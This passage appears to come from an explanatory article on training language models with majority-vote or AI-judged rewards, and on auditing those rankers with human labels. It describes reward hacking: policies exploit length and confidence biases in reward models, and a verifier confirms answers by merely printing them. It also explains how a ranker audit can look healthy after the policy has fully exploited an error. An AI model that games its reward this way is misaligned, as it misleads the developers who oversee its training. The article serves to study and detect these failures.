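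Suppose that 10 of 16 samples for 17 × 24 give the answer 398, four give 408 and two give other numbers. 398 wins an ordinary vote. If the programs confirm only the four samples that give 408, and each confirmed sample counts as five votes, 408 wins by 20 votes to 10. With a weight of two, 398 would still win by 10 votes to 8. A weight of five worked best among those Liao and colleagues tried. Ignoring all unverified samples worked less well, and they suggest that this is because it leaves the policy with less variety to learn from and makes training too sensitive to the verifier's mistakes.

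The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from the easiest test to the hardest.

| Test | Before training | Majority vote | Verified vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |

Verification helped most on hard problems, where the majority is more likely to be wrong. On MATH-500, it added 0.2 points at the easiest level and 2.0 at the hardest. The five-point gain on AIME amounts to only one and a half of the 30 problems.

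Half of that gain remained when the verifier judged solutions without running code, with accuracy on AIME at 18.3%. Letting the policy run code itself, with no separate verifier, produced worse results than ordinary voting. Liao and colleagues suggest that the vote then mixed reasoning errors with errors in using the tool.

The method also needs a competent verifier. With a half-billion-parameter verifier, a small policy's average accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for ordinary voting. The verifier often copied the policy's answer into a program that only printed it, so the answer was confirmed whether or not it was correct. Zhou found a similar problem with AI judges, which caught far more errors once they had to commit to their own answer.

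None of the training sets had more than 500 problems, so these results don't show whether verification would prevent the collapses seen on larger sets. A program can also confirm a mistake if the verifier misreads the problem in the same way as the policy, and it can't check answers to questions such as career advice.

### Taking the label from somewhere else

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to get a second check on a model's answers from the model itself. In one, a larger model rephrases each question and the policy answers both wordings. The majority answer to each wording then becomes the label for the other, so the policy can't earn the reward by being consistent on one wording alone.

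In the other version, a slow-moving copy of the policy, called the teacher, casts the votes. After each step, its parameters become

teacher = α · previous teacher + (1 − α) · policy

where α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, the teacher covers half of the distance to a stationary policy in about 69 steps. At 0.9999, it would need about 6,900. A sudden change in the policy therefore barely affects the next vote.

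The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests, calculated from the published scores. DAPO-14k is the English part of the DAPO problems.

| Model and training set | Majority vote | Rephrased questions | Slow teacher | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 58.6% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 55.7% | 57.5% | 56.2% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 38.8% | 40.9% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
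| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | 57.9% | 57.4% | 61.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO-14k | 46.9% | 51.0% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO-14k | 35.0% | 36.1% | 39.0% | 40.7% |

On DAPO-14k, training with rephrased questions still collapsed, while training with the slow teacher stayed stable. Rephrasing probably failed because the policy still writes both sets of answers. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably do so however the question is worded, and if a policy answers 1 to every question, 1 will be the majority answer in both sets.

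Much of the benefit of rephrasing may come from having more questions. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary voting to train on the original and rephrased MATH questions together, and got more than half of the improvement for both Qwen3-8B and Llama. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, later tested what appears to be the rephrasing version on five models and six benchmarks. It beat ordinary majority voting in only two of the 30 combinations, though they trained directly on the test questions, unlike in the original experiments.

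The evidence for the slow teacher is better. Freezing the teacher lowered Qwen3-8B's average on DAPO-14k from 61.3% to 58.5%, so the labels need to improve with the policy. But a slow teacher still follows the policy, so if the policy keeps moving towards a wrong answer, the teacher will eventually move there too, unless training ends first.

### Should weak votes count?

A vote won with 10% of the samples is usually less reliable than one won with 90%, but GRPO can treat the two as equally important. It subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share f of the samples matches the winning answer, each of them gets a push of

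√((1 − f)/f)

This is 3 when f is 10% and 0.33 when f is 90%. Multiplying by the share of samples gives 0.3 in both cases, so the total push towards the winning answer is the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, by Yu, He and colleagues, also finds that this step can amplify false signals, and traces most of the noise to answers with moderate agreement.

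One remedy is to withhold the reward when no answer has a clear lead. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) reward the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the earlier example, the wrong answer had 40% and the right one 30%, so the 10-point lead is too small and neither earns a reward. Their method also penalises answers that have less than 12.5% of the samples and come from solutions with above-average uncertainty about each next token.

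With 32 samples per question, the method raised Qwen2.5-3B's average on five tests from 33.1% under ordinary voting to 34.7%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 41.6% to 49.3%, but most of that gain came from Minerva, a test on which ordinary voting became unstable. The average gain on the other four tests was 2.8 points.

Withholding weak rewards wasn't enough alone. Without the penalties for unlikely answers, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.2% on AIME 2025 and 37.7% on AMC, compared with 2.6% and 39.4% under ordinary voting. The thresholds probably left the model with too little to learn from. Even the full method did worse than ordinary voting when the same model trained on Minerva, which contains physics problems. Yan and colleagues point out that correct answers to these problems can differ in rounding or form, which splits the votes for the correct answer.

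Wang and colleagues keep the weak votes but make them count for less. Their method builds several training pairs per question, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. If ν is the probability that the current policy's implied preferences give to a pair's ordering, the pair's weight is proportional to

ν^(1/b)

where b is larger when more samples agree. Take two pairs with ν of 0.8 and 0.4. If b is 1, their weights are 67% and 33%. If b is 0.25, they are 94% and 6%, so training concentrates on the pair that the policy already orders as the vote does. Such a pair requires only a small update, and the upper limit on the total update falls by about a third.

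They report that this method matched or beat the best competitor in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, with 18 clear wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed. Both collapses happened on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with models that initially solved less than 1% of them, so a small training set is not always safe.

These methods miss any error that nearly every sample shares, as do the thresholds and weights that Prasad and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues don't try to correct such errors, because in general nobody can identify them without outside information.

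### Where do human labels help most?

People can supply that information, but having them label everything would bring back the costs that automation was supposed to remove. Liu and colleagues connect the choice of what to label with experimental design, the branch of statistics about getting the most information from a limited number of observations.

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and agrees with people on 78% of them, and the developer can afford 650 human labels. If people relabel random pairs, they will correct about 143 errors and raise agreement to 79.4%. If the developer can find a group of pairs in which the judge is wrong 60% of the time, relabeling 650 of those pairs will correct about 390 errors and raise agreement to 81.9%.

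In the dialogue experiment by Xu and colleagues, having humans label targeted pairs raised the policy's win rate by 8.9 points over AI labels alone. Human labels on random pairs raised it by 3.3 points, and human labels on every pair raised it by 6.5. Targeting produced about 20 times as much gain per human label as labelling every pair, though their relabelling of the data may explain some of it.

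A weakness of targeted human review is that the developer needs some sign that a label is doubtful. If the judge model favors longer answers with high confidence, people may never review its worst errors.

The correction by Xia and colleagues instead needs a random sample of human labels, and its value depends heavily on the judge. In the earlier length example, where the judge agreed with people on 78% of pairs, adding the corrected AI labels to the original 1,000 human labels was as useful as adding about 290 more human labels. If the judge agreed with people on 90% of pairs and still erred only towards length, the gain would be about 1,140 human labels.

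A developer who targets human labels at certain pairs can't also use those labels, unadjusted, to estimate how often the judge is wrong. In the 10,000-pair example, the judge is wrong on 60% of the targeted pairs but only 22% of all pairs. Weighting each label by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection corrects the estimate, but only if every pair had some chance of being selected. It is simpler to set aside part of the labeling budget for random pairs and estimate the error rate from those.

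### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Once human labels have revealed a bias, the obvious next step is to remove it from the reward. A study from May 2026 shows why this can go wrong. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = original reward − λ · (number of tokens)/100

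They tried λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four runs each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't responsible. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who measured only that and answer length would have considered the correction a success.

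A policy penalised for length can still raise its reward by sounding sure, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. The penalty discourages phrases that express doubt because they take up space, and many reward models already favour confident wording. Some of the lost accuracy could also come directly from the shorter answers, which leave less room for reasoning. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

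They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer, because the outcome depends on what the policy can produce. Suppose a corrected reward model still gives one extra point for unjustified confidence, and β is 0.2. If the reference policy sounds unjustifiably confident in 2% of its answers, the best policy does so in 75%, compared with only about 1.5% if the reference policy does so in 0.01%. The reward model's score on a fixed test would be the same in both cases.

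Published corrections rarely come with enough evidence to show that they work. Of 30 works that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed, none measured both the trained policy's true quality and its other biases well enough to confirm success. They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers pooled, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest reward models were biased towards shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. The pooled figure was misleading because policies learn from answers to the same prompt.

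One recommended safeguard is to optimise answers against the corrected reward, starting from at least two different reference policies, and then measure length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. This can show whether one bias has replaced another, but only among the biases measured.

### What would an audit look like?

Human labels can also test the ranker during training. Suppose people label 400 randomly chosen pairs and the ranker agrees with them on 78%. The 95% margin of error is

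1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22/400) = 0.041

or about four percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 74% and 82%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 pairs. The difference between two such audits has a margin of nearly six points, so a fall from 78% to 74% could easily be chance. At the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, an audit of 400 pairs costs $520.

The pairs used to check the ranker against human judgement have to come from the current policy, because the original model may rarely make the mistakes that training has since encouraged. Suppose the ranker always prefers answers with a certain feature that doesn't make them better. It then agrees with people half the time when only one answer in a pair has the feature, compared with 78% of the time on all other pairs.

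| Answers with the feature | Pairs in which only one answer has it | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (original model) | 3.9% | 76.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 77.4% |

If an automatic ranker wrongly favours answers with a certain feature, an audit against human rankings would find almost nothing wrong on the original model's answers. Halfway through training, an audit on the current policy's answers would clearly reveal the error. By the end, agreement with humans has recovered even though the policy has fully exploited the error, because nearly every answer has the feature and the ranker can no longer use it to favour one over another.

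People should also compare the current policy's answers with those of a saved earlier version, without knowing which is which. If the automatic reward keeps rising while people's preference for the new answers stays near 50%, the policy is probably learning what the ranker rewards rather than what people prefer. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error around 50% is about five percentage points.

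Agreement between the ranker and people can fall even if the ranker hasn't become worse, because people also agree less with one another on answers from a trained policy. Having two people label each pair helps distinguish a worse ranker from harder pairs. If agreement between people falls as well, the pairs have probably become harder. If only the ranker's agreement with people falls, the ranker is the likelier cause.

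Measuring agreement within groups of pairs also helps expose bias. The judge described earlier, whose errors all favoured longer answers, agreed with people on 78% of pairs overall but on only 56% of pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. With 200 such pairs in the audit, the margin of error on the 56% figure is about seven points, which is small enough to reveal the bias.

Between audits, developers can monitor how varied the policy's answers are, which needs no human labels. The same answer appearing across unrelated questions, as in the collapse that Ye and colleagues recorded, is much more worrying than rising agreement among answers to a single question, which may just mean that the policy has learned the answer. For free text, the equivalent of a repeated answer would be rising similarity between answers to different prompts.

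Variety can also fall while accuracy improves. After Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 with ordinary majority voting, its single-sample accuracy on AMC rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, but the share of AMC problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 67.5% to 54.2%. With their selective method, the share fell only to 60.2%.

The best time for an audit is before the trained policy becomes the next reference model or supplies the next batch of answers, while the developer can still go back to the saved version. After another round, the policy may produce the correct answer too rarely for even a good ranker to find it.
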